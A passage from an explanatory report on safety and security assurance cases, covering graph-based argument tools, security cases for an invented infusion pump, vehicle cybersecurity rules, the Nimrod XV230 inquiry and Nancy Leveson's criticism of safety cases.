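People still have to interpret the data. Thirty failures may mean that the software has become worse or that an update made it log minor faults it used to ignore. Someone must decide which claims are in doubt and whether the pumps can stay on the wards in the meantime, since withdrawing them could delay treatment. People also set the threshold, and a manufacturer that wants to avoid reviews could set it too high.

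This work does not prove that dynamic cases work in service. The 2015 proposal used an aviation example to motivate the approach and identified what a formal version would need. In 2023, Denney, Menzies and Pai still described their extension of the idea as ongoing work. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) adds a method for updating people's confidence in a claim as indicators change, and tests it with several analyses and one case study.

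### Duplication, drift and redrawing

*Weaving the Web of Assurance* (Karpati, Gao and Carte, 2026) gives three reasons why large safety cases are hard to maintain.

The pump's rate software, limiter and alarm all need a steady power supply, so an author who draws the argument as a tree has to repeat the claim about the supply in three branches, and may later correct only two. Engineers may also change the design in their own files while the argument stays as it was. After each change, somebody has to redraw the diagrams by hand for reviewers.

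GSN goals can share support, so the complaint about duplication applies more to arguments that people draw as trees than to the notation. In either case, the diagram can drift from the design and need redrawing, because the two are usually kept in separate documents.

Karpati and colleagues propose storing the information in a typed property graph. This is a directed graph in which every node and link has a defined type and can carry data. Their nine node types include hazards, required properties, parts of the design, tests and evidence. An evidence node can hold a date and the period for which the evidence is valid. Software generates a GSN diagram from the graph when a reviewer wants one, so nobody has to update the diagrams by hand.

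The maker could query such a graph for every claim whose evidence is older than drug library version 8, and would get the replay of typing errors and the clinical review in one list. Other queries find hazards that no requirement addresses, or evidence that has expired. After a change, the software follows the links and lists the items to reconsider, but people decide whether they still hold.

Another mechanism adds the same requirement wherever it applies. In one example, a security rule allows a reactor's protection system to send data to a diagnostic tool but never to receive any. A second rule, for the tool's artificial intelligence (AI), would have the tool send acknowledgements back over the same path. The software detects the conflict and rejects that part of the second rule, because the engineers marked one-way communication as a constraint that nothing may override.

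Some of this goes back to the 1990s, when Wilson and colleagues' version of SAM kept fault trees and other analyses in a shared database. One analysis could use another's results, and the program could check whether every hazard's risk was at least acceptable. The 2026 proposal goes further by making the database the authoritative record and generating the argument diagram from it.

Karpati and colleagues acknowledge that a reader who sees only the generated diagram may miss links in the underlying graph. The program also cannot supply a reason that nobody entered, so a strategy may read only "Argue by refinement". Queries, like Kelly and McDermid's method, cannot find a dependency that nobody recorded.

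Karpati and colleagues call the approach conceptual and experimental. They developed it with help from Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot and have tried it on representative examples, but not at industrial scale. Next they plan to have a language model extract safety information from public applications for nuclear licences, with people adding entries where needed, and then run fixed queries on the resulting graph. They want to know whether reviewers find problems faster or more reliably this way than by reading the documents. They recognise that the language model may misread an application, in which case reviewers would be checking a graph that differs from what the applicant wrote.

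## Security arguments, from the 2000s

In the pump's argument, G6, the claim about intruders on the ward network, is still undeveloped. Since about 2000, security engineers have tried to write arguments that can support such a claim, and most of them started from the safety case.

### Why security engineers borrowed the safety case

Researchers presented tools for security assurance arguments at a 2001 conference of DARPA, the US defence research agency. An international working group on assurance cases for security published an article in 2006. *Arguing Security*, an American introduction to the subject, uses GSN to argue about buffer overflows, which are coding errors that let a program write past the memory set aside for its data. It advises authors to demand more evidence where an attack would do more harm or the threat is more serious.

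In Britain the interest came partly from evaluators. CESG, the government's technical authority for information security, certified cryptographic products and tested systems by trying to break into them. CESG's *Security Assurance Cases* (2011) describes a report it commissioned from the University of York on the motivation for security cases. Alexander and colleagues, who wrote the report, thought that a case could direct evaluators to the critical parts of a system and summarise a vendor's thinking about security. An evaluator given only a list of features, such as passwords and signed updates, can confirm that each exists without learning which attack it should stop.

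Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2020), in *Security Assurance Cases*, reviewed 51 papers on security cases and collected the reasons researchers gave for using such cases. Eight papers cited compliance with standards and regulations, and six cited the success of assurance cases in safety. But success in safety is a weak reason to use assurance cases for security unless the method still works against an intelligent opponent.

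### A security claim for the pump

Suppose the maker now develops G6. Each statement below supports the one it is indented under, except C4 and A5, which are linked to the strategy by InContextOf.

- G6. An outsider who reaches the ward network cannot make the pump give a harmful overdose.
  - S5. Argument over each path in the attack tree.
    - C4 (context). The outsider has skill and money but never touches a pump.
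    - A5 (assumption). The tree contains every path open to such an outsider.
    - G12. The pump ignores any change of rate that arrives over the network.
      - Sn6. Review of the network software.
    - G13. A stolen password is not enough to log in as a technician over the network.
      - Sn7. Report by outside testers who tried to break in during March.
    - G14. The pump rejects any software or drug library without a valid signature.
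      - Sn8. Tests with forged updates and libraries.
    - G15. Nobody can alter an update before the maker signs it.
      - Sn9. Audit of the maker's software servers.

The argument includes G15 because a tampered update that the maker has signed would pass every test in Sn8. The maker does not rely on the limiter in the argument, because an intruder can keep trying until the limiter fails.

G4, the claim about equipment failures, specifies a frequency. G6 instead relies on a description of the attacker, given in C4. That description does not cover a resentful technician, so the maker could defend G6 successfully without addressing the threat he poses.

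### How an opponent weakens the evidence

Suppose that in June somebody publishes a way to forge signatures that the pump's checker accepts. The pump hasn't changed, and the test report in Sn8 still accurately records the forgeries the testers tried, but G14 is false. It was also false in March, although the maker had reasonable grounds to believe it, and the publication has now made the flaw easy to exploit. The bench tests of the limiter don't become outdated in this way, because no publication can make the limiter fail more often.

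The maker therefore has to watch for news about every component it uses, as well as for changes to the pump. It can also put an expiry date on Sn7, so that somebody repeats the test even if no news arrives. The date is a guess, since an attacker who finds a new method may keep quiet about it. Data from the wards helps less with attacks than with failures, because faulty rate software leaves errors in the log, whereas an intruder who controls the software may be able to delete them.

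Secrecy is a further problem, because a complete security case lists the attack paths, the defence against each and the evidence for that defence, which would save an intruder much work. The maker might show the chief medical officer only the goals and keep the solutions private, but then she could read G14 without seeing which forgeries the testers had tried. An independent evaluator could read the full case in confidence, but she would have to trust the evaluator, and the case would lose some of its other critics. A technician could object that the limiter shared a power supply because he could read assumption A2. If the security case is private, a technician who knows that the pumps still accept an old factory password cannot check whether the argument accounts for it.

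The weakest claim is usually A5, that the team has found every attack path. The safety argument rests on a similar assumption about hazards, but a gap there does less harm. If 20 equally likely faults can each cause an overdose and the maker removes 19, the risk falls by 95 per cent. If the maker instead blocks 19 of 20 attack paths, an intruder who knows the last one can still get in, and the only gain is any extra effort or money that path requires.

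The maker cannot prove A5, but it can test it by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 12 paths and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The second team has found two-thirds of the first team's paths. If it found the same share of all paths, there are 15 in total, and the teams have found 14 between them. The estimate of 15 is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy paths. Still, if the two lists had hardly overlapped, the maker would have a good reason to drop A5.

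### Where safety and security conflict

Suppose the hospital also wants to stop visitors from changing the rate at the bedside. The maker adds a PIN for nurses and locks the keypad for five minutes after three wrong entries. This makes the pump more secure, but the lockout could delay a nurse who needs to change the rate at once because a patient's blood pressure is collapsing.

As an illustration, if one infusion in 10,000 needs an urgent change, 200 of the pumps' 2 million infusions will need one. If a flustered nurse locks the keypad in one of every 100 such cases, two patients will wait five minutes for a change they need immediately. The hospital can estimate that loss, but it has no comparable figure for the number of visitors the PIN would stop, so it can't choose simply by subtracting one from the other.

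A common compromise is an emergency button that bypasses the PIN, sounds an alarm and records the event. A visitor can press it too, so the chief medical officer would be accepting the risk that a visitor has access for a minute or two before staff arrive.

This conflict can be hard to see in the argument because its two sides are in different branches. The PIN supports a goal about deliberate misuse, while the delay counts against G3, the claim about underdose. The maker could add a goal such as "A nurse can change the rate within ten seconds, even after a wrong PIN" and link it to both branches. An engineer who later lengthens the lockout would then have to check both.

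Updates cause similar trouble. The maker may be able to repair the signature checker within days of the June announcement, but testing the new software for safety might take six weeks. During that time the wards would give about 30,000 infusions on pumps with a known flaw. Installing the repair immediately would restore G14 but cast doubt on G11, the claim about how often the rate software fails. The hospital could disconnect the pumps and have technicians load drug libraries by hand, but correcting a wrong dose limit would then take longer.

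Mohamad and colleagues found that many approaches treated safety and security cases as the same. They thought it natural to reuse experience from safety but wanted more research into whether these approaches suit security. Other papers in their review presented combined arguments, which at least give an author a place to record conflicts between safety and security.

### Generating the graph from a description of the system

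If people forget attack paths, software might find more of them by working through a description of the whole system. Tippenhauer and colleagues built a prototype for this, called CyberSAGE. It produces what they call a security argument graph from four inputs:

- **Goal:** the property to protect, which in their example is the availability of a process.
- **Workflow:** the steps of the process and who or what performs each one.
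- **System description:** the devices that fill those roles, the parts of each type of device, and a map of the network.
- **Attacker model:** the possible attack steps, and the access or knowledge that each requires.

The software starts with the goal as the only node. It takes one node at a time, looks for a rule that fits, and adds the nodes that node depends on. It repeats this with the new nodes until no rule fits any of them. The table applies the seven rules to the goal "New drug libraries reach the pump".

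| Input | What the rule adds | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | The last step of the process | The pump installs the library |
| Workflow | The step before it | A server sends the library |
| Workflow | The role that performs a step | Something must act as the server |
| System description | The device that fills the role | A computer in the basement |
| System description | The parts of the device | Its hardware and operating system |
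| Attacker model | An attack on a part | Exploiting a flaw in the operating system |
| Attacker model | What the attack requires | Access to the hospital's network |

If a rule calls for a node that already exists, the software reuses it, so a server that stores and sends the library appears only once. Tippenhauer and colleagues tried the method on an electricity network in which a central computer reads the voltage from a sensor and adjusts a small power source, such as a wind turbine or an electric vehicle. CyberSAGE drew a graph of about 50 nodes in less than a second. The central computer took part in three separate actions, so it was critical to the process. Tippenhauer and colleagues added that it might still be less of a security risk than the equipment in the field because it stood in the company's back office, a difference that the graph's connections alone do not show.

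Each node can also hold a number, such as the probability that its property is true, and an expression for combining the numbers of the nodes beneath it. The 2014 paper doesn't calculate any results. It refers to an earlier paper for the method and reports that CyberSAGE contains a refined version.

Such a calculation needs the same care as a fault tree. Suppose the basement server stays available with probability 0.9, everything else always works, and each node multiplies the probabilities beneath it. Storing the library gets 0.9. Sending it depends on both the storing step and the server, so it gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The right answer is 0.9, because the same server performs both steps and they succeed or fail together. The multiplication counts the server twice even if the graph shows it only once.

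A link in these graphs means "depends on", so they are closer to fault trees than to GSN arguments. They contain no justification for the 0.9 figure. The software applies every listed attack to every matching device, including any an analyst might overlook, but it cannot add unlisted attacks. The prototype also handled only single-step attacks, whereas an intruder may need several steps.

### Arguments about security requirements

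From 2005, Charles Haley and colleagues developed another approach, which starts from a single requirement and examines whether the system satisfies it. Their "satisfaction argument" has a formal part, which proves that the requirement holds if certain claims about the system and its surroundings are true, and an informal part, based on Toulmin's model, which supports those claims.

For the pump, the requirement might be that only the hospital's pharmacists can change the drug library. In the formal part, the pump accepts only libraries signed with the pharmacy's key, and only pharmacists can use the key, so the requirement holds. Most of the doubt is in the second premise. The informal part might support this premise with the claim that the key is on a card which pharmacists carry. Somebody could object that a pharmacist may leave the card in the reader, and the author could reply that the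 card also needs a PIN.

This form includes a place for the objection, and the original CAE scheme does not. Franqueira and colleagues (2011) found objections by searching public catalogues of known weaknesses and attacks. This catches common mistakes more reliably than working from memory, but a new attack is unlikely to be in a catalogue.

Dan Ionita and colleagues at the University of Twente wanted something that people could use in an ordinary risk assessment. They treated the assessment as a game in which one side proposes attacks and the other answers with defences, and they built spreadsheets, and later a program called ArgueSecure, to record the exchange. In the slides for their later comparison, *Graphical Modeling of Security Arguments*, Ionita, Ford and colleagues explain that assessments are collaborative and often revisited, and that nobody can formally prove that a large system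 of people and machines is secure, so they wanted decisions that others could trace, defend and reuse.

Ionita and colleagues compared ArgueSecure and the spreadsheets with OpenArgue, a tool from the requirements research. They concluded that links between threats, risks, mitigations and parts of the system are the core of all these methods. A graph is a natural way to show such links, but it has to stay readable as it grows, and they thought the graphs needed to become easier to draw and explore.

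The pump's graph quickly becomes large enough to be a problem. If each of the 14 attack paths has three defences and an analyst thinks of two ways round each defence, the graph has 14 + 42 + 84 = 140 nodes before anyone adds evidence. Haley's method handles one requirement in depth, so covering the pump would take many such arguments. A simple exchange of attacks and defences covers more of the pump, but it may not explain why a defence should work.

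### What researchers had tested by 2019

Mohamad and colleagues searched three research databases in January 2019. They got 8,440 results, filtered them to 44 papers, and added seven by following references. Only 12 of the 51 papers had an author from industry.

The papers contained 26 approaches to building a security case. Sixteen covered both argument and evidence, but five of those gave no example of evidence. Another six concentrated on the argument and four on the evidence. The most common way to divide a claim was by the results of an analysis of threats, vulnerabilities, assets or risks.

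Thirty-six papers tried to validate their ideas.

| Type of validation | Papers |
|---|---|
| Illustration, usually a worked example in a research setting | 21 |
| Case study | 11 |
| Experiment | 3 |
| Observation during a project | 1 |

Researchers not involved in writing the paper did the validation in only five of the 36. Mohamad and colleagues reserved the term "case study" for work in an industrial setting, but one of the 11 case studies used the sliding car door example from ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars. One of the illustrations was a system for pumping insulin, quite close to the invented pump, and the researchers who wrote that paper also wrote the case and judged it.

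None of the reviewed papers opposed security cases or reported that its validation had failed. Mohamad and colleagues recognised that researchers publish successes more readily than failures. One of them did most of the paper selection, though the others checked it periodically. Even with these limits, the review shows that researchers had mostly demonstrated that people could write security cases, and had done much less to test whether writing one made a system harder to attack.

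The review also found 16 software tools, of which only one, Adelard's editor for safety cases, appeared in more than one study. Few of the approaches addressed whether an argument covered all the relevant claims, or how much confidence the evidence justified.

### Car makers and the vehicle rules

Two sets of vehicle rules have since made these gaps more pressing. ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 international standard for road vehicle cybersecurity, requires a "cybersecurity case", an argument for the security of the vehicle system or component, supported by development records. Developers must identify what is worth protecting, describe the threats, rate the harm, trace attack paths and decide what to do about each risk. They rate how feasible an attack is, for example by the time, expertise and equipment it needs, but do not have to estimate how often it will happen.

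UN Regulation No. 155 is law in the countries that apply it, and the European Union has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. A car maker needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system. Before the approval authority lets it sell a type of vehicle, the maker must assess the risks, put safeguards in place and test them. It must also watch for attacks on vehicles already on the road and report to the authority at least once a year. A maker that has written a security case for ISO/SAE 21434 can use it to organise much of the material, though the regulation does not explicitly require one.

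Before the standard was final, Mohamad and several colleagues began studying what the industry needed. For *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (2020), they worked with two large vehicle makers. At a workshop in one company, three groups of four employees came up with 13 ways they would use a security case in their jobs. Ten security experts ranked the most valuable uses, and the researchers then interviewed people who would be involved, including a senior company lawyer. They also found 13 regulations, standards and guides from markets such as the European Union, the United States and China that required or suggested security cases, some only implicitly.

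In *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, Mohamad (2023) compared these needs with published approaches and found that none met them adequately. His group's method, CASCADE, starts from the things worth protecting, follows ISO/SAE 21434 and includes checks on the argument's quality in the case. For the pump, such a check might be a claim that the list of things to protect is complete.

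Security experts at one vehicle maker judged that CASCADE would fit the company's way of working. This was an opinion based on an example headlamp system from the standard, not a measurement on a production vehicle. When two researchers separately matched the standard's requirements to the parts of a CASCADE case, they agreed on 71 per cent and settled the rest by discussion. Two companies could therefore follow the same standard and put the same material in different places.

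The group also tried CASCADE with a large maker of medical devices, where it found 17 uses for a security case and linked the case to the company's existing table of safety risks. Using the method required changes to the company's process, including a new role and extra criteria for deciding when work was finished.

*Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (2024) reports on seven group discussions at six companies about who produces, maintains and collects security evidence. Individual teams mostly handled the evidence on their own, without a company-wide framework, and the difficulties were more often organisational than technical. At the pump's maker, for example, the testers' report from March could be on one team's server while the person responsible for G13, in another department, does not know that it has expired.

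## The Nimrod inquiry and the critics, 2006 to 2012

Fourteen British servicemen had already died, in part because of a gap between the people who held the evidence and the people who relied on it. The head of the inquiry blamed their aircraft's safety case, and critics of safety cases have cited his report ever since.

### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and everyone on board died. The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 had been the first to enter service, in October 1969. According to a later speech by Haddon-Cave, the fire began in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that no automatic extinguisher covered.

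Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. A military board of inquiry still worked out the probable cause from photographs and recording equipment. Fuel had collected in a compartment near the joint between wing and fuselage and had met a hot-air pipe. According to the Ministry of Defence's announcement of the findings (WiredGov, 2007), the fuel probably reached the pipe through a gap between two types of insulation.

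That pipe was the cross-feed duct. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, it let the crew shut down an engine and restart it in flight with hot air from another engine. The manufacturer fitted it in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 to feed an extra air-conditioning unit, and added permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought the most likely source of the fire was fuel that overflowed during refuelling, followed by a leaking fuel coupling.

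Haddon-Cave published *The Nimrod Review* on 28 October 2009. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary, in which he calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He also concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

The aircraft's manufacturer, by then part of BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, cites the review's figures that the work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

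Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, but this was weak evidence. If, for illustration, the design would cause a catastrophic fire somewhere in the fleet once in 40 years on average, the chance of 30 years without one would be about 47 per cent. The refuelling equipment had been permanent for only some 16 years when the team finished the safety case, and a fleet with this flaw would have about a 67 per cent chance of going that long without such a fire.

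### How hazard H73 became "Tolerable"

The safety case listed the fire hazard from the hot-air duct as H73, and the history of that entry shows that a team can record a hazard without recognising how serious it is.

1. BAE Systems did not assess H73 properly. It left the hazard "Open", meaning unresolved, and "Unclassified". Across the whole case it left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. One hazard could carry both labels, as H73 did, so the two figures cannot simply be added. Many of the open entries had only a vague recommendation for further work.
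2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much was still open.
3. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the BAE Systems reports. The project team had not read them carefully either, and it also signed.
4. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", and the team still had four months of work on the safety case ahead of it.
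5. The project team then had to settle the hazards that BAE Systems had left. It classed H73 as "Tolerable", on grounds that Haddon-Cave called "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic".

The record looked better after step 5 than after step 1, although nobody had made the aircraft safer. Once an open hazard is marked "Tolerable", the next reader can no longer see that work remains and will assume that somebody has done it.

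The team leader, Air Commodore George Baber, later admitted mistakes in the hazard assessment at the inquest, according to Army Technology, and said it was a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe. In a fault tree, the fire would sit above an AND gate with two inputs, fuel in the compartment and exposed hot metal. Whenever hot air flowed through a duct with a gap in its insulation, the second input was already true, so a single leak could complete the cut set.

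### What a graph could have exposed

Suppose the project team had been obliged to argue for its verdict on H73 in a graph. An invented version might look like this:

- The fire risk from the hot-air duct is tolerable.
  - Fuel seldom enters the compartment.
    - The couplings seldom leak.
    - Refuelling in flight does not spill fuel into the compartment.
  - Fuel in the compartment seldom touches hot metal.
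    - The insulation covers the duct without a gap.

Each of the three lowest claims would have prompted someone to look for evidence. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s counted against the first, and an engineer with a torch could have checked the third. The rupture on XV227 would also have belonged in the argument, because escaping hot air can damage the fuel system's seals and make leaks more likely.

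Other faults would have survived any change of notation.

| Fault | Could a graph have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards open | Yes, as goals with nothing beneath them |
| The project team called H73 tolerable on poor grounds | Partly. The author must cite some evidence, but a reader has to judge it |
| Three modifications over 20 years brought fuel and hot metal together | Only if the author checked the claims against the aircraft itself |
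| BAE Systems hid how much work remained | Only if the ministry received the whole graph, and not a summary |
| QinetiQ signed reports it had not read | No |
| The ministry gave the project to a fairly junior person without enough supervision | No |

The last three faults arose from how the ministry had organised the work. It had bought a document, and the contractor gained from its acceptance. The adviser hired to check the contractor's work did not do so, and the customer, in Haddon-Cave's phrase, "outsourced its thinking". The ministry was also short of money. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes a goal of cutting the output costs of the military's logistics organisation by 20 per cent in about five years. A review team had warned in 1998 that the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands could threaten the fleet's safety.

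A graph with 40% of its goals marked as undeveloped would probably have been harder to overlook at a handover meeting than the same information spread through several reports. But a contractor that wanted to hide those goals could have shown only the graph's top two levels.

### Reform instead of abolition

Haddon-Cave described the ministry's safety case regime as "ineffective and wasteful", but recommended keeping safety cases and changing how people wrote them. He wanted the ministry to bring the work in-house and make the cases more focused, proportionate and relevant. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes him as saying that the cases should be "about managing risk, not assuming safety". He also called for an independent authority for military airworthiness and four principles: leadership, independence, people and simplicity.

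The government responded to the inquiry on 16 December 2009. According to slides by the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the defence secretary accepted 62 of the 84 recommendations in full and 18 in principle. He rejected four, including the proposal to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". The authority, which was the centre of the reform, began work on 1 April 2010.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation reproduces Haddon-Cave's list of common shortcomings in its guide for inspectors. They include cases made long and repetitive to justify the invoice, language that readers cannot follow, and authors who lose sight of the main dangers among the details. The faults that the regulator itself lists from nuclear sites resemble what happened with H73. Authors defer problems they should have solved to a "forward action plan" with no firm date, or make an unsupported assumption early in the case and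 later treat it as fact. The regulator tells inspectors to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe".

The reform did not fix the problem quickly. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which draws on research the authority commissioned and received in October 2016, acknowledges that military safety cases were still "all too often" collections of evidence with nothing to connect it to the overall claim. The manual calls for a structured argument that covers training, people and maintenance as well as equipment, and that the organisation keeps up to date.

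### Fallacies in cases that had not failed

Haddon-Cave examined one safety case, and did so because the aircraft had crashed. Inquiries rarely examine bad safety cases for systems that have had no accident. A contributor to a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, pointed out that it is often wrong to infer from an argument full of holes that the system is unsafe. We can therefore learn from Nimrod how a safety case fails, but not how many others have the same faults.

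In 2006 *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, reported a small attempt to examine safety arguments without waiting for a disaster. The researchers found eight industrial safety arguments in public sources and chose the three that people without expert knowledge of the field could follow. Two of the researchers read each one separately, marked any reasoning they thought faulty and wrote down why. They then compared notes and agreed on a list.

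| Safety case | What they read | Fallacies on the agreed list |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of bulleted text | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 2 pages of GSN | 14 |

In the first case, the claim that there was enough evidence for the design of the pilots' training rested on four premises. Three stated only that somebody had specified parts of the training, which has no bearing on whether the design was valid. The argument in the airspace case was that the whole was safe because each region was safe, but it did not cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Rushby's example of wheels and wings shows the same problem. The reviewers found the waste case the most convincing, although it gave no evidence for its claim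 to treat uncertainty pessimistically.

These totals do not show that GSN produces more fallacies than prose. The two GSN cases were preliminary studies, and a diagram may make a bad step easier to see.

The agreed lists contain 45 fallacies, but 15 of them are a single inference that the first case repeated. Counting it once leaves 31 different faults, only five of which both reviewers had noticed. Greenwell and colleagues attributed this partly to one reviewer having more training in logic. Even so, the small overlap is a reason to be wary of relying on a single reviewer.

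They also compiled a list of fallacies for others to use. They started from five general catalogues, which had between 32 and 107 entries each, removed the fallacies they thought unlikely in a safety argument, and merged the rest into 33 fallacies in eight groups. Two of these fit the Nimrod case well. "Arguing from ignorance" means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it, unless somebody has searched thoroughly and found nothing. "Ignoring available counter-evidence" describes the response to the rupture on XV227. But the researchers left out wishful thinking, which they thought unlikely to appear explicitly in a safety case, and deliberate deception, because they assumed that safety arguments contain none. The Nimrod's file shows why a reviewer cannot rely on that assumption, since the text of an argument does not reveal that a contractor has kept quiet about unfinished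 work.

Greenwell and colleagues concluded that fallacies are prevalent in safety arguments, but they studied only three safety cases, too few to establish this. Even if the three had been a random sample, finding fallacies in all of them would be compatible, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, with only about 37 per cent of safety cases containing any. The sample was not random, because the researchers could use only public cases that were easy to follow. They examined the form of the arguments and did not test whether any of the 31 faults made a system more dangerous.

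### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known case against the method in November 2011, while Americans were debating whether to copy the British offshore regime after Deepwater Horizon. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), she objected mainly to the goal of arguing that a system is safe.

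People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to read doubtful evidence as support, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The invented pump shows how this can happen without any dishonesty. A maker that wants to demonstrate the limiter's reliability can run 1,000 bench tests on a steady power supply, and the limiter will stop the motor in about 999 of them. These tests won't reveal the shared fault, which is the most likely cause of an overdose. A maker that wants to know how the limiter could fail would lower the supply voltage and probably find that fault within ten tests.

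Leveson therefore wanted analysts to look for ways the system is unsafe, which STPA, her own method of hazard analysis, is also meant to do. She also objected that there was little evidence that safety cases work. Sujan et al. (2016), writing about health care, cite her and another critic on the lack of evidence that safety cases help regulators oversee an industry.

Leveson's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, published by the MIT Energy Initiative, describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. It states that the Nimrod accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. Haddon-Cave did condemn paper safety, but in his executive summary he blames the poor quality of this safety case and holds that a good one would have saved the aircraft. His report supports Leveson's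 account of how safety cases go wrong better than it supports abandoning them.

### How the replies hold up

One criticism, that engineers produce safety cases only at the end of development, was easy to answer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins rejected it in their 2020 defence of the practice, and British military software standards had required preliminary safety cases in the 1990s. Work on the Nimrod safety case, however, started more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service, when the design was settled and a serious finding would have meant grounding or rebuilding the fleet.

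Leveson's weakest point was her comparison of accident rates between industries. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Offshore crews work in storms and above high-pressure gas however they are regulated, so comparing them with workers in other industries reveals little about the effect of the law. A fair test would compare the same work under two regulatory regimes.

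The mailing-list contributor doubted that safety cases create a special bias. He knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities, which certify against set standards, and to safety-case regulators, and he saw no difference in how the assessors worked. He also thought standards could introduce their own biases, and cited one international standard's weak requirements for reusing software that a company claims is "proven in use". That claim is close to the reasoning that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". His evidence is one person's experience, but it is a fair reminder that every applicant for approval wants to pass. A fixed list of tests limits the applicant's freedom to choose favourable evidence, but it offers no protection against hazards that nobody considered when writing the list.

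Habli and colleagues, who defend safety cases, concede that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that a case free of the bias is extremely difficult to write, and may be impossible. The defenders also note that nobody has shown whether most other safety activities are effective or worth their cost. They are right, so Leveson's demand for evidence applies to her preferred methods too, but this gives a regulator no reason to spend money on safety cases.

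Independent review is the most common answer to the bias, and the Nimrod safety case nominally had it. The adviser was a separate company with its own technical staff, but it approved the case without reading the reports. Its independence from the author was not enough, because nobody made it do the work or penalised it for failing to. The low overlap between the findings of Greenwell's two reviewers suggests that a safety case needs several reviewers, even when they are conscientious.

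A better answer is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the case. For every important claim, the author would have to record what people would expect to see if the claim were false, who had looked for it and what they found. Later researchers have given such doubts, called defeaters, a formal place in the graph. For H73, the search would have required no new research. The old leaks were on record, XV227's duct had burst before the team finished, and the gap in the insulation was visible.

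The rule can also turn into a formality. An author in a hurry can write "none found" beside every claim without searching, and BAE Systems was working in a hurry. The people who search must have nothing to lose by finding a problem, and whoever receives their report must be able to ground the aircraft. The ministry's Nimrod project team wrote the last part of the case and accepted the whole of it, while also having to keep the fleet in service. Offshore, HSE could refuse a case and did not operate any platforms itself.

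## Comparison with other assurance methods

A company can seek assurance without writing an argument by following a standard, paying a laboratory to attack its product, or proving mathematically that a program is correct. An assurance case can use the results of all three methods as evidence, but none alone covers everything the chief medical officer needs to know about the pump.

### Three kinds of assurance

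NIST ranks the general approaches from weakest to strongest:

- **Axiomatic:** people accept a belief on faith, often because nothing has contradicted it. The view that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" fits this description. So does the belief that a product is safe because it complies with a standard.
- **Analytic:** people rely on tests or analysis. They no longer have to trust the product itself, but they do have to trust the method, which may rest on false assumptions or leave out important details.
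- **Synthetic:** people reason about how all the pieces of evidence fit together, as in an assurance case.

The table applies these definitions to the main methods. A single method can involve more than one kind of assurance.

| Method | Kind | What goes in | What comes out | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist or audit | Axiomatic | A list of required features or practices | A record of which ones are present | An auditor |
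| Prescriptive software standard | Axiomatic, using analytic evidence | Requirements, plans, code and tests | Records showing that the developer met each objective | The regulator |
| Common Criteria evaluation | Analytic | A product and a statement of its security claims | A report and a certificate | A laboratory and a national certification body |
| Quantitative risk assessment | Analytic | A model of possible accidents, with failure data | Frequencies and consequences | Whoever sets the tolerable risk |
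| STPA | Analytic | The losses to prevent and a diagram of who controls what | Unsafe actions, their causes and new requirements | The engineers, with no pass mark |
| Formal verification | Analytic | A precise specification and a program or model | A proof, or a case in which the program breaks the specification | Software checks the proof, and people judge the specification |
| Assurance case | Synthetic | Claims, and results from the other methods | An argument about the whole system | A regulator, customer or independent reviewer |

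Despite the ranking, synthetic assurance can be weaker than testing alone. The Nimrod's safety case was synthetic in form, but thorough tests without any argument would have given the ministry better grounds for confidence. NIST accepts that synthetic assurance depends on expert judgement and is never complete. A good argument can add to the value of tests and analyses but cannot replace them.

### Aviation's software standard

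*Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* (Rushby, Xu and colleagues, 2015) describes the explicit argument as the main novelty of assurance cases, since standards essentially specify only the evidence. For example, a company can meet DO-178C, the standard for software on commercial aircraft, without presenting such an argument.

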